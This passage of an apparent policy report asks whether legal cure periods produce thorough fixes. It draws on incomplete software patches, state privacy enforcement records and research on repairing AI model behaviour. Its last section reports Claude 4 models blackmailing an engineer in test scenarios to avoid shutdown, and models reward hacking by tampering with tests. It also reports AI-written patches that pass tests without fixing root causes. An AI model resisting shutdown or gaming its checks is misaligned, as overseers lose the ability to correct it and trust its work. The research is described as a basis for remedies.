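Most of the extra patches were harmless. In 830 cases, developers made the same repair in several versions of a program or in related projects. But in 641 cases, about 2.6% of the 25,113, the first patch was incomplete. In another 119, a patch introduced a new bug.

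Qi and colleagues give the time between the first and last patch for 518 of the incomplete patches. In 336 of these cases (65%), the last patch came within a day of the first, probably because someone noticed the mistake at once. Only 37 took longer than 30 days.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*. They cite earlier research that found a higher figure, with incomplete fixes making up 12% of all security fixes. Their definition also covers patches that introduce a new flaw, but that explains little of the difference, because adding all 119 such cases to the 641 would raise the open-source figure only to about 3%.

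| What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited zero-days in 2020 that were closely related to public vulnerabilities | 6 of 24 (25%) | Stone |
| Exploited zero-days in early 2022 that were variants | At least 9 of 18 (50%) | Stone |
| Exploited zero-days in all of 2022 that were variants | 17 of 41 (41%) | Stone |
| Bugs ZDI was buying in 2022 that came from bad patches | 10% to 20% | Hurley |
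| Patched open-source vulnerabilities whose first patch was incomplete | 641 of 25,113 (2.6%) | Qi and colleagues |
| Security fixes in earlier research that were incomplete | 12% | Liu and colleagues |

Attackers choose which flaws to exploit, and this explains much of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Suppose vendors released 10,000 patches in a year and 260 of them (2.6%) were incomplete. Attackers would need to exploit only 17 of those 260 to produce the 2022 figure, even though more than 97% of the patches had worked. They have good reason to look at patched code, since they can learn from a patch for a known flaw which code is weak and what the vendor thought the problem was.

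The databases also miss many failures, so 2.6% is probably too low. Qi and colleagues found cases in which one CVE number had several patches. But a vendor that repairs a failed patch often gets a new CVE number for the second attempt, as Microsoft did for Internet Explorer and SharePoint, and the database may not link the two numbers. Liu and colleagues had this problem with Linux. They searched 17 bug trackers and databases for words such as "incomplete", read the descriptions by hand and ended up with 26 cases.

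Counts of second patches miss failed fixes that were never patched again. *X.js* (2026) describes tests of known vulnerabilities in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. For 94 advisories, the sample attack still worked on the version that the advisory listed as patched. Some of these advisories may have given the wrong version number. But for two packages, the attack also worked on the newest release, which every advisory listed as safe. One of the two had more than 980,000 downloads a week.

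The true rate for ordinary patches is therefore probably above 2.6% but far below the 41% among exploited zero-days. A regulator would overestimate how often cures fail if it heard only about those that failed publicly, and underestimate it if it relied on its own closed files.

### Whether the deadline is to blame

None of these figures shows that deadlines make fixes narrower, because vendors might write the same incomplete patches without a deadline.

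The causes researchers have identified are mostly mistakes of understanding. In some of the 26 Linux cases, the symptoms of a crash misled the developer. For one flaw in 2015, the first patch was meant to stop the crash itself, and a second patch added the locking that the code needed. In other cases, the developer understood the cause but overlooked similar code elsewhere. A 2016 flaw affected several of the kernel's file systems, and the first patch repaired all but one. In the remaining cases, the developer knew what was wrong but made a new error while repairing it.

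A vulnerability report can also lead a vendor to make a narrow fix. Qi and colleagues note that reports often describe only one path of attack, so vendors patch that path first and learn about the others later. Stone also criticized researchers, many of whom report a bug and never look at how the vendor fixed it. A notice under an AI law that quoted a single conversation would also encourage a narrow fix, because the developer would start with that conversation however long the cure period was.

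Extra time does not always produce a thorough fix. Mozilla found a memory error in Firefox in November 2018 and patched it in December 2019, with no deadline from an outside researcher. In April 2020 it had to patch a variant a few steps away in the same chain of code. Mozilla listed the variant as exploited, though Stone doubted that anyone could have used it in practice.

Stone, however, shared Willis's worry about speed, and wrote that protecting users quickly and patching comprehensively can be "in tension". Qi and colleagues list pressure to respond quickly among the reasons for multiple patches, but don't measure its effect.

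A thorough repair can take longer than 90 days, as it did for a flaw in how Windows handles printing. Microsoft's June 2020 patch changed what an attacker had to send but left the flaw in place. Microsoft learned of this in September and released a more complete patch four months later, in January 2021.

Much of the pressure for speed comes from sources other than disclosure. Childs blamed companies that would rather put their engineers on the next version than maintain the one they have sold. Jerry Murphy, a consultant whom Hurley also interviewed, said companies skip full testing because customers need the fix immediately. In a 2021 survey of 31,743 people by the software company JetBrains, 44% said they had fewer than one tester for every ten developers, which a longer deadline would not change.

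Economists have studied how deadlines affect the speed of patches more closely than how they affect patch quality. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang found that once a vulnerability became public, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This finding supports Project Zero's view that publicity makes vendors act.

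Arora, Telang and Hao Xu had earlier modeled the choice of deadline in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a vendor left alone usually patches later than is best for society, because its customers bear much of the harm from attacks. A public body can correct this by shortening the time before disclosure. When the economists also let the vendor choose the quality of its patch, a longer period did not always lead to a better patch. This makes sense, since a vendor that gains little from quality may spend the extra weeks on something else.

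This is evidence against expecting broad fixes just from extending a cure period from 60 days to 120. The extension would do little for a developer that intends to fix only the reported case, because extra time helps those that already want to repair the underlying cause and can't finish in 60 days.

Developers could avoid part of the conflict by blocking the problem quickly and fixing it properly later. Qi and colleagues found a planned sequence like this in only 16 of their 1,646 cases. In one, the developers of the teaching platform Chamilo first blocked access to the folders where attackers could place dangerous files, and 16 days later they changed how the software handled uploads. Developers may use temporary measures more often than this suggests, because many are never recorded as patches. But the small number is some reason to doubt that a developer will return to make the proper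 fix unless someone requires it.

### More bugs, found by AI

In 2026, AI systems began finding vulnerabilities faster than vendors could repair them. The number of vulnerabilities made public that year passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Microsoft fixed a record 622 in its monthly update in July.

More patches also seem to be failing now. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security searched published vulnerability records for fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete or open to bypass. The share of such fixes had been low and steady for years, but in 2026 it rose about eightfold for open-source fixes on GitHub, a site where developers share code (Markovic, 2026, *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*).

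The rise doesn't prove that vendors are writing worse patches, because AI has also made it easier to find what a patch missed. Scrutiny affects the numbers. Fixes for bugs that attackers had exploited were about four times as likely to be reported broken as other fixes from the same vendors, and Yomtov thought this was probably because more people study them.

Failed fixes were especially common for types of bug that developers usually repair with a list of blocked inputs. In March 2026 the developers of Roundcube, a webmail program, tried to stop attackers from using links to reach private network addresses. Their check blocked those addresses but missed other ways of writing them, as well as domain names that led to them. Closing the gaps took three more rounds of fixes, in May, July and August. Blocking one phrasing of a request to a chatbot similarly misses other phrasings of the same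 request.

AI also writes patches, often narrow ones. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that researchers at Northwestern University gave AI coding agents 112 real security bugs. The newest model they tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but its patches passed the software maintainers' tests for the fix only about 61% of the time. In *P2Patch* (2026), an AI system tried to break AI-written patches that had already blocked the original attack, and it succeeded in 41 of 101 runs.

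In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models repair six serious vulnerabilities. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added checks that passed the tests without addressing the root cause. Newer models may do better, but an agent judged only on whether the reported attack still works has little reason to look further. A developer that used such an agent to cure a violation could get a fix that stops the reported attack but leaves the underlying cause in place.

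If no test checks for a repair, a later change can undo it without anyone noticing, as happened with WebKit. *PoCEvolve* (2026) found that 70.2% of a sample of 26,803 patches for known vulnerabilities contained no test files, though some projects keep their tests elsewhere.

Project Zero responded to these changes with a new policy on November 13, 2026. It now publishes every bug 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has released a patch. The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers are now much more likely to find the same bug during the wait and can work out an attack from a patch almost immediately.

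Vendors had warned Project Zero against moving too fast. Some might fix the bugs it reported ahead of more serious ones that had no deadline. Others might decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. Both could happen under a cure window, where a developer might neglect a worse, unreported defect to deal with the one in the notice.

The new policy also drops the special rule for variants, so a variant apparently gets its own deadline like any other bug. Project Zero will still track whether vendors have fixed a bug and tell them if they haven't, but this no longer affects when it publishes. Silvanovich explains that the team often had to write to a vendor several times before they agreed on whether a bug was fixed. AI was finding several bugs a week in products where the team once found a few a year, so these negotiations were becoming unmanageable.

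Project Zero's experience is discouraging for anyone who wants an attorney general to refuse new cure periods for variants of a violation. Project Zero has some of the world's best security researchers and had followed a similar rule for almost seven years, but gave it up when the number of cases grew. It could drop the rule because it publishes its findings regardless. A cure law can't avoid the question, because someone has to decide whether the company has cured the violation to know whether a penalty can follow.

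The shorter deadlines may at least show whether time pressure makes fixes narrower. A researcher could compare bugs that Project Zero reports to the same vendors shortly before February 2, 2027, with 90-day deadlines, and shortly after, with 60-day deadlines. The researcher would have to search every patch for variants with equal effort, follow all the patches for the same length of time, and count failures that receive new CVE numbers. Vendors know the date in advance and may change how they work before it, and AI tools will keep improving throughout.

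The comparison would also need many patches. Reliably detecting a doubling in the share of incomplete patches would take about 750 patches under each deadline if the share rose from 3% to 6%, or about 160 if it rose from 12% to 24%. Project Zero had made just over 2,100 reports with a 90-day deadline in its first 11 years, but at the rate its researchers now find bugs, they may have enough patches before the deadline gets shorter again in 2028.

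## What companies changed under consumer and privacy cure periods

State privacy laws provide the closest existing record of cure periods in use. Their cure periods last 30 or 60 days, and California, Connecticut and Oregon have published accounts of what companies did during them. These accounts are weaker evidence than the software studies in one respect, because the office that sent the notice also judged the repair and wrote the report, whereas anyone can test a released patch.

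### California's 75%

California's attorney general began sending notices under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) on July 1, 2020. A year later, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75% of notified businesses had "addressed the alleged CCPA violations within the 30-day window" (quoted in Mintz, *California AG Releases Important CCPA Enforcement Information*, 2021). Goldberg and Hansen cite this figure in favor of public enforcement.

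The other 25% were either still within their 30 days or under investigation, according to Duball's *California attorney general offers CCPA enforcement update, launches reporting tool*. Leaving out the companies that still had time gives a higher cure rate. If 10 of every 100 notified companies still had time left, then 75 of the remaining 90 had cured, or 83%. If 20 still had time left, the rate was 94%. Bonta's office refused to disclose how many notices it had sent, according to MediaPost's *Most Companies Cure California Privacy Violations After Notices, AG Says*, so the 75% could represent 30 companies or 300.

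Bonta was pleased with the response. "We're not seeing resistance, stiff-arming or foot-dragging," he told reporters, adding that most businesses want to comply and need to know how. Charlotte Lunday, a privacy lawyer whom Duball interviewed, thought the notices had also shown companies how Bonta's office read some ambiguous parts of the law, a benefit that supporters of cure windows expect.

By August 2022 California Attorney General Bonta sounded less patient. He said the cure right let businesses avoid liability "after they are caught" and that there were "no more excuses". The mandatory cure period ended on January 1, 2023. The California Privacy Protection Agency could still choose to give a company time to cure (Inside Privacy, 2022).

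### What 27 companies did

California Attorney General Bonta's office also published *CCPA Enforcement Case Examples*, which briefly describes the alleged violation and the company's response in 27 anonymous cases. Bayer suggests that Texas publish similar descriptions of its AI settlements. The table sorts the California cases by the deepest change described in each.

| Deepest change | Companies | Example |
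|---|---|---|
| Notices, web pages or contracts | 14 | A toy distributor rewrote its privacy policy |
| Handling of requests | 10 | A data broker stopped demanding proof of identity from people opting out |
| Data collected or sold | 3 | A mobile game removed advertising software that shared players' data |

Seven of the 14 companies in the top row could also fit in the middle one. Three added a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link, which changes a web page but has no effect unless someone acts on the requests. A location data broker rearranged and clarified its opt-out page. The headings of three more cases mention new ways to submit requests, but the text describes only a better privacy policy. Moving all seven would leave 7 companies in the top row and 17 in the middle one.

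Even the bottom row may overstate what companies changed. One example, about an electronics seller, has the heading "Stopped Selling Personal Information". According to the text, the seller worked with its privacy vendor to honor opt-outs and to avoid sharing data in ways that legally amounted to a sale. The seller may have kept the online trackers on its site under a different contract. A social media company in the same row went further and removed every third-party tracker from its app and website.

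A change lower in the table is not always a broader fix. The CCPA generally allows a business to sell adults' data if it discloses the sale and lets people opt out. A company that sells no data but forgot to say so can cure the violation by adding a sentence to its privacy policy, just as correcting one digit would cure a wrong crisis-line number. But if the policy was wrong because the company doesn't track where its data goes, the new wording will be wrong again after the next change to the website. The case descriptions rarely give enough detail to tell these situations apart.

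A social media app that had been slow to answer requests for access and deletion made the clearest broad fix. It answered the outstanding requests and changed its response system so that it would answer later ones on time. Quality managers would call the first step a correction and the second a corrective action. Two media conglomerates added the missing opt-out link to all their digital properties, which resembles what Stone calls a comprehensive patch.

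A classified advertising site made a poorer fix, adding the missing information to its privacy policy in legal jargon that an ordinary reader could not follow. The site rewrote the policy after the attorney general sent another notice. It seems to have faced no penalty for its first attempt, much like a developer whose cure period is renewed.

Most of the cures also changed only future conduct. An analysis on JD Supra gave the example of a data broker that had sold personal information without offering an opt-out link. The broker added the link, which would not necessarily address the data it had already sold. The attorney general's office had warned that a cure "may require more than just starting to comply with the law", but adding the link was apparently enough in this case.

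### Connecticut's sweeps

From July 2023 until the end of 2024, Connecticut's privacy act gave companies 60 days to cure violations. In the first six months, the attorney general's office sent more than a dozen notices to companies in fields such as retail, fitness and home improvement. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Report on Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2024) lists faults including missing or confusing disclosures and opt-out links that did not work.

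The office then checked privacy notices in batches it called sweeps. By April 2025, three sweeps had produced more than two dozen cure notices, and nearly all the recipients had taken steps to comply, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025). Of the nine kinds of change the office listed, eight were to the wording or layout of the privacy notice, such as removing a false suggestion that customers must pay to use their rights. The ninth was adding or repairing ways to make a request. The office did not count how many companies made each change, so Connecticut's cures can't be roughly sorted as California's can.

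One of the nine changes involved contradictory notices. Some companies had stated that they did not sell data while other parts of the same notice indicated that they did, and they cured this by removing the conflicting language. A company could do that and keep selling data as before, though its customers would then know about the sales.

Cases outside the sweeps went deeper, and in two of them the privacy notice and the underlying practice were separate problems. After news reports that connected cars were collecting and sharing highly personal data, the office sent a carmaker a cure notice and broader questions. The carmaker quickly rewrote its privacy notice to distinguish customers' data from employees' data, but this did not address the data collection that had caused the concern. The office kept the matter open and extended its inquiry to other carmakers.

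The other case began when a resident who had just completed chemotherapy received an advertisement for cremation services. The office found that the mailing list had used only names, ages and zip codes. The cremation company responded to a cure notice by disclosing where it got its data. The analytics firm that had picked the recipients made a larger change after receiving an inquiry letter. It promised to leave all sensitive data about Connecticut residents out of future marketing campaigns. Because this changes which data the firm uses, it should prevent many related complaints, but only in Connecticut, which has about 1% of the country's population.

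A telehealth company made a deeper change under a cure notice. It replaced its process for getting patients' consent to use health data, added disclosures and carried out a formal risk assessment.

### Oregon's closed cases

From July 2024 until January 1, 2026, Oregon gave companies 30 days to cure privacy violations. In the first six months, the state's privacy unit opened and closed 21 cure matters, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025). The unit then had two attorneys and two analysts working full-time, so the record supports the argument that notices let a small office reach many companies.

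The unit sent 20 data brokers what it called "light" cure letters. In these it cited no specific faults and asked only that the brokers mention the Oregon law in their online privacy notices, which they could do by adding a paragraph.

The unit closed another 11 matters in the first quarter of 2025. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Quarterly Enforcement Report* (2025) explains that closing a matter meant the company had addressed the issues the department identified. By July 1 the unit had closed 38 matters that began with consumer complaints. None of these figures is a cure rate, because the department kept open matters confidential, did not say how many letters went unanswered, and counted some matters that involved only a request for information.

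The department's second *Enforcement Report* (2025), which covers the full year, describes problems that continued across the industry. Oregon residents can ask a company for a list of the specific businesses that received their data. Nineteen complaints concerned companies that claimed to offer this right but did not handle the requests correctly. A review of those companies' web pages would have missed this failure. Other companies told customers to download or delete their own data through their accounts, which left out marketing profiles and other records that customers can't see.

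Complaints did not fall noticeably while the unit was closing cases. Oregon received 110 in the first six months, an average of 55 a quarter, and then 47, 57 and 51 in the next three quarters, through September 2025. Complaints are a poor measure of violations, because the department was advertising its complaint form and many complaints concerned matters the law didn't cover. Still, the counts show no sign that other companies followed the example of those that cured their violations.

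Oregon let the cure right expire. The department had warned in another *Quarterly Enforcement Report* (2025) that it might start using civil investigative demands instead of cure letters. In Stoel Rives' *Oregon Privacy Compliance in 2026*, two lawyers say investigators open cases on their own initiative, sometimes after automated website scans. They also mention companies that failed to apply deletion requests to internal marketing profiles, which a website scan would not detect.

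Colorado's 60-day right to cure privacy violations expired on January 1, 2025, the same day as Connecticut's. Colorado does not appear to have published cure figures. In August 2025, it joined California and Connecticut in writing to businesses that seemed to ignore the Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells every website a person visits not to sell their data. The letters asked for immediate compliance, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026). The states still sent warnings after their cure rights expired, but companies could no longer count on getting one.

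### Companies that did not cure

Sephora, the cosmetics retailer, received notice in June 2021 and did not fix the alleged violations within 30 days, according to Troutman. Trackers on its website let other companies build profiles of shoppers, down to the brand of eyeliner or prenatal vitamins in their baskets. Sephora did not tell customers that this was a sale of their data, and it ignored the Global Privacy Control. In August 2022 it agreed to pay $1.2 million.

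The settlement required Sephora to disclose its data sales, honor opt-outs, correct its contracts and report to the attorney general. It did not require Sephora to stop selling data. The electronics seller in California's published examples had a very similar fault and cured it without a penalty by making some of the same changes. In this pair, enforcement added a penalty and monitoring but did not produce a noticeably more thorough fix. One pair is weak evidence, and Sephora also had a cure period before it settled.

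DoorDash, the food delivery company, lost its protection for a different reason. In January 2020 it gave customers' names, addresses and order histories to a marketing cooperative in a single transfer, in exchange for the chance to advertise to other members' customers. The California Attorney General alleged that this was a sale and that DoorDash had failed to cure it. According to the state's complaint, the data had already passed to other companies, and DoorDash could not put its customers back where they would have been without the sale. The same office seems to have applied a much less strict standard for a cure to the data broker with the missing link. DoorDash settled for $375,000 in February 2024.

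In November 2023, the Connecticut Attorney General's office sent the ticket marketplace TicketNetwork a cure notice because its privacy notice was largely unreadable and had broken request forms. The company had 60 days, until January 2024, to fix these faults, but it did not finish until that December. It repeatedly and falsely told the office that it had fixed them, according to the Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $85,000 Settlement with TicketNetwork* (2025). The office could check these claims by looking at the website, but it would be much harder to catch a chatbot developer that falsely claimed to have fixed a problem in its training.

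Texas gives companies 30 days to cure violations of its privacy act, and this cure period has no expiration date. To avoid a lawsuit, a company must also send the attorney general a statement much like the one in the AI act, and tell the affected consumer that it has dealt with the violation if it has their contact details. In January 2025 Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity. The state alleged that they had paid app developers to include software that tracked drivers through their phones, and had not cured the violations after notice. A cure would probably have required getting drivers' consent or collecting less data, and the companies' business depended on that data.

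Three of these four companies were collecting or passing on data for commercial gain, while TicketNetwork mainly had to repair a web page. This fits the idea that companies cure faults that are cheap to fix and resist curing expensive ones. However, attorneys general choose which failures to take to court, and they may prefer cases about the sale of data.

### When paying one customer is enough

Older consumer laws let customers sue, but many require them to write to the business first. These laws usually define a cure as making up the customer's loss, so a business can often cure a violation without changing its practices.

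Massachusetts, for example, requires a consumer to send a written demand 30 days before suing under chapter 93A. If the business makes a reasonable settlement offer in that time and the consumer rejects it, a court can limit the consumer's recovery to the amount offered. The court compares the offer with that consumer's injury, and the business does not have to promise anything to other customers. A business that refuses the demand in bad faith can owe double or triple damages. The state's highest court explained in *Slaney v. Westwood Auto* (1975) that the demand letter is meant to encourage settlement and control the amount of damages.

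The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act requires consumers to give 60 days' notice before suing and limits what they can recover if they turn down an adequate offer. In *Hines v. Hash* (1992), the Texas Supreme Court held that when a consumer sues without notice, the court should normally pause the case rather than dismiss it, so that the two sides have time to settle. None of this requires the business to look for other customers with the same complaint.

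Indiana's statute has the most relevant distinction. It separates an "uncured" deceptive act, in which the business received a complaint and did not fix the problem, from an "incurable" one, which was part of a scheme to mislead. To cure, a business can offer to change the transaction to match what the customer reasonably expected, or to cancel it, but either remedy fixes only one sale. A business that deceived a thousand people through carelessness could cure the one complaint it received, though it would have no right to cure if it had deceived them deliberately. The distinction makes sense for fraud, but it would not help with the agreeable chatbot, whose developer intended no harm and whose defect affects everyone.

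In some decisions under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which has a special rule for class claims, correcting the problem for one customer was enough, and in others it was not. In *Benson v. Southern California Auto Sales* (2015), a used-car buyer sued after the dealer had made a timely and appropriate offer of correction. The Court of Appeal refused to make the dealer pay the buyer's legal fees because the offer to that one buyer had already barred the claim for damages.

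In *Kagan v. Gibraltar Savings and Loan* (1984), a bank had advertised retirement accounts without a fee and then planned to charge one. When a customer complained on behalf of everyone affected, the bank told her that she would not have to pay. The California Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough and let her class action go ahead, because a business could otherwise settle with each person who complained and keep charging the rest. Under *Valdez v. Seidner-Miller* (2019), a dealer also could not make its offer of a remedy depend on the customer giving up the right to an injunction, which can stop a practice.

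How many people the complainant represents therefore matters a great deal in these cases. An attorney general who sends a notice about a chatbot already acts for the public, but if the notice describes a single conversation, the developer could still treat the matter as a dispute with one user. Compensating the user who received the medication advice would resemble the offer in *Benson*, and the chatbot would still give the next user the same answer.

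### What outsiders found

Independent tests of privacy compliance were not designed to measure the effects of cure periods. In 2020, shortly before California's attorney general started sending notices, Consumer Reports asked volunteers to opt out of data sales at 214 data brokers registered in the state. On 42.5% of the sites, at least one of three testers could not find the required link. One of California's published cures involved a data broker that a consumer group's report, quite possibly the one on this test, had criticized for lacking the link. The broker added it after receiving notice, so the public test and the official notice both contributed.

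In 2025 Consumer Reports tested whether 40 online retailers respected the Global Privacy Control, and 12 appeared not to. By then Sephora's $1.2 million settlement was more than two years old and California's mandatory cure period had ended. This test and the earlier one can't serve as a before and after, because they covered different companies and duties. But 12 out of 40 is a lot for a rule that had already been enforced against a well-known retailer, and it suggests that ending a cure right does not by itself produce compliance.

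A researcher could do a better study by using old copies of websites in public archives to compare privacy notices and trackers before and after Connecticut's cure right expired. But most large companies run one website for the whole country, so a change in one state's law affects visitors everywhere and leaves few sites for comparison. States also rarely name the companies that cured, so researchers usually can't check whether a repair lasted.

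The enforcers' reports don't fill that gap, since they mostly don't cover what happens after a case closes. The best information on repeat violations concerns a separate duty to report data breaches within 60 days. Connecticut sent 63 warning letters about late reports in 2025 and dozens the year before. The Connecticut Attorney General has said that a company that reports late again after a warning may face a higher penalty for a willful violation, but the office has not published how many warned companies were late again.

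### Why the cure rate is high

Most companies responded, usually within weeks, and some made substantial changes, which counts in favor of cure periods. Bonta's explanation that companies wanted to comply but had not known how also fits many of the cases, since a missing paragraph about a new state law looks more like neglect than strategy.

The same record would appear if enforcers had mainly written to companies about faults that are easy to fix. Suppose that 75 of every 100 notices concern wording and links, and companies cure 95% of those. The other 25 concern the collection or sale of data, and companies cure only 15%. The overall rate is then

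0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 15% = 75%

which matches California's figure. Companies could also have cured every kind of fault 75% of the time. Bonta's figure is compatible with both, and only the second would be good news about difficult repairs.

The way offices look for violations makes them likely to pick out faults that are easy to fix. Staff can read a privacy notice in a few minutes without asking the company for anything, which is how Connecticut ran its sweeps and how Oregon decided which data brokers should get its light letters. Faults visible on a web page tend to be curable by editing the page. The office can confirm the cure by rereading it, so its count of cures is fairly trustworthy for this type of fault but uninformative about others.

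Connecticut has more or less confirmed this. When new rules on minors' privacy took effect in October 2024, the legislature asked the attorney general to report how many violations companies had cured. Over the next year the office issued only two violation notices under those rules. The attorney general explained that the office relied more on requests for information because many of the issues were complex, not visible on the surface and "not easily 'fixed.'" The office's report doesn't say how many violations were cured.

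The issues included how messaging apps let strangers contact children and whether games passed children's data to advertisers. To check the games, the office had to run them on phones and trace where the data went. Chatbot sycophancy is much more like these problems than like a missing link, and the office is treating it that way. It is currently investigating a chatbot company over design features that allegedly harmed minors.

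## Whether a model's behavior can be fixed at its cause in 30 to 60 days

A company can correct a privacy notice in an afternoon, but a developer whose chatbot agrees too readily with users has to find out why, make a change, and check that it worked without making the model worse in other ways. Several quick changes can stop the reported case within the cure period. Fixing the cause usually takes longer, although recent experiments suggest that some of the changes required are smaller than expected.

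### Why there is no faulty line to correct

Programmers write software as instructions, so an engineer can usually trace a failure to particular lines. A language model's behavior comes from training instead. The developer first trains the model to predict a huge amount of text. Then, in post-training, the developer trains it on examples of good answers and gives its own attempts scores, called rewards. Both stages adjust billions of numbers inside the model, and no single number holds the tendency to agree. The developer chooses the examples and the rewards but can't directly see what the model has learned from them.

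In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied faults that developers had accidentally taught their models. Developers assemble post-training data from many collections, each with its own purpose, and a model can pick up patterns that nobody intended. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13.

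The researchers looked for causes in Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, which has published all of the model's post-training data. Their tool starts from a faulty answer, finds the 1,000 closest matches among features of the training answers, and counts what the questions behind them have in common. When a question used formal words, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code that nobody had asked for. The tool traced this to coding exercises written in an elaborate style. One collection of these exercises contained 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" in the data.

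Tülu 3 had another fault, almost the reverse of the agreeable chatbot's. Ai2 had included about 11,000 examples that taught the model to push back against users and flatter them less. About 250 of these corrected false claims about inventions in users' questions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true claims about inventions too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues then trained versions with fewer of those examples, or with extra examples about true inventions. Both changes reduced the fault, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

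This fix was broad and involved only 250 of about 940,000 examples. But the researchers had access to the whole set, and they traced faults only to example answers, not to rewards, which can also strengthen or weaken a behavior.

Developers with full access to their own data can still be unsure what caused a model's behavior. In fictional test scenarios in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) lists three explanations that Anthropic considered. Its safety training might have encouraged the behavior by accident, the behavior might have spread from training on other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap. Experiments pointed mainly to a gap. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail occurred when the model was acting on its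 own with tools such as email. Each explanation would have called for a different repair, so a developer that guessed the cause incorrectly could have spent its whole cure period on the wrong repair.

### Changes that leave the model alone

The shallowest change is an output filter, a second program that checks the model's answer and blocks or replaces it before the user sees it. Because the filter doesn't alter the model, it can't damage the model's other abilities. But it misses whatever its designers didn't think to look for, and it can block harmless conversations. A filter against advice to stop taking medication might block answers to a patient who is coming off a drug on a doctor's orders.

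A developer can also change the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This takes no training, and Murray and colleagues found that such instructions can suppress particular faults. But they work only in products that include them, and their effects are hard to predict. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers fitting Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, most of these models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. They gave that name much more often when the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. The training was deliberately strange, but a developer that adds "do not encourage users to stop their medication" should still test how the instruction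 changes the model's behavior.

Withdrawing a faulty product or feature stops every variant of the failure in it, but users also lose everything useful it did. Going back to an earlier version of the model takes less away from users, but it works only if that version doesn't have the same defect.

OpenAI used several of these changes together on a harmless fault. Its models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins far too often because a reward meant for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with creature metaphors. The personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. On average, a "Nerdy" response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response.

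According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in mid-March 2026, which reduced mentions of goblins in the model then in use. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5, the next model, had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins again when they tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex as a workaround.

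Retiring the personality could not have fixed the problem completely, because a third of the mentions came from elsewhere. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse the model's answers as training data. A defect can therefore remain after developers remove both the feature where it began and the reward that caused it.

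### Changes to the model

In targeted fine-tuning, the developer trains the existing model a little more on examples of the desired behavior. A deeper change is to remove the examples or rewards that caused the fault and repeat the training that used them. The deepest change is to train a new model from the start. Any of these can introduce new faults, as Ai2's training examples against flattery did.

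Fine-tuning can leave part of the problem in place even when the model passes its tests. Dubiński and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one bad habit starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The repaired model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers told it to format its answers like code, the rate of harmful answers rose to 0.41%.

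The remaining failure rate of 0.41% is small, and by most standards the repair worked. But that rate could still cause a lot of harm in a widely used product. With a million such conversations a day, it would mean 4,100 bad answers daily.

Diluting the bad examples worked much less well. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless chat, GPT-4o behaved well on ordinary questions, but under the coding instruction it gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers mixed poisonous fish recipes with safe recipes for other dishes. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions but gave some to questions about fishing trips and the maritime industry.

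The extra examples that helped Tülu 3 showed correct answers to the type of question the model got wrong, whereas the fish experiment included no safe fish recipes. Perhaps good examples help most where they overlap with the bad ones, and a developer can arrange that overlap only if it knows what the bad ones were.

Anthropic found the same problem in more realistic training. In November 2025, its researchers Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published a study of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without properly doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that its program must pass. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in other situations. Anthropic then gave them standard safety training on chat-like conversations. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misbehavior fell to zero in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where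 the model carried out tasks with tools.

Anthropic got better results by adding an instruction, during the training in which the model learned to cheat, that cheating was acceptable there. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. The proposed explanation is that models learn from their earliest training text to associate cheating with bad conduct in general, and the instruction breaks that association. The technique reduced the wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started to use it in training its commercial models. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) notes that the models could still learn to cheat, so a developer that wants to end the cheating too has to repair the tasks that reward it.

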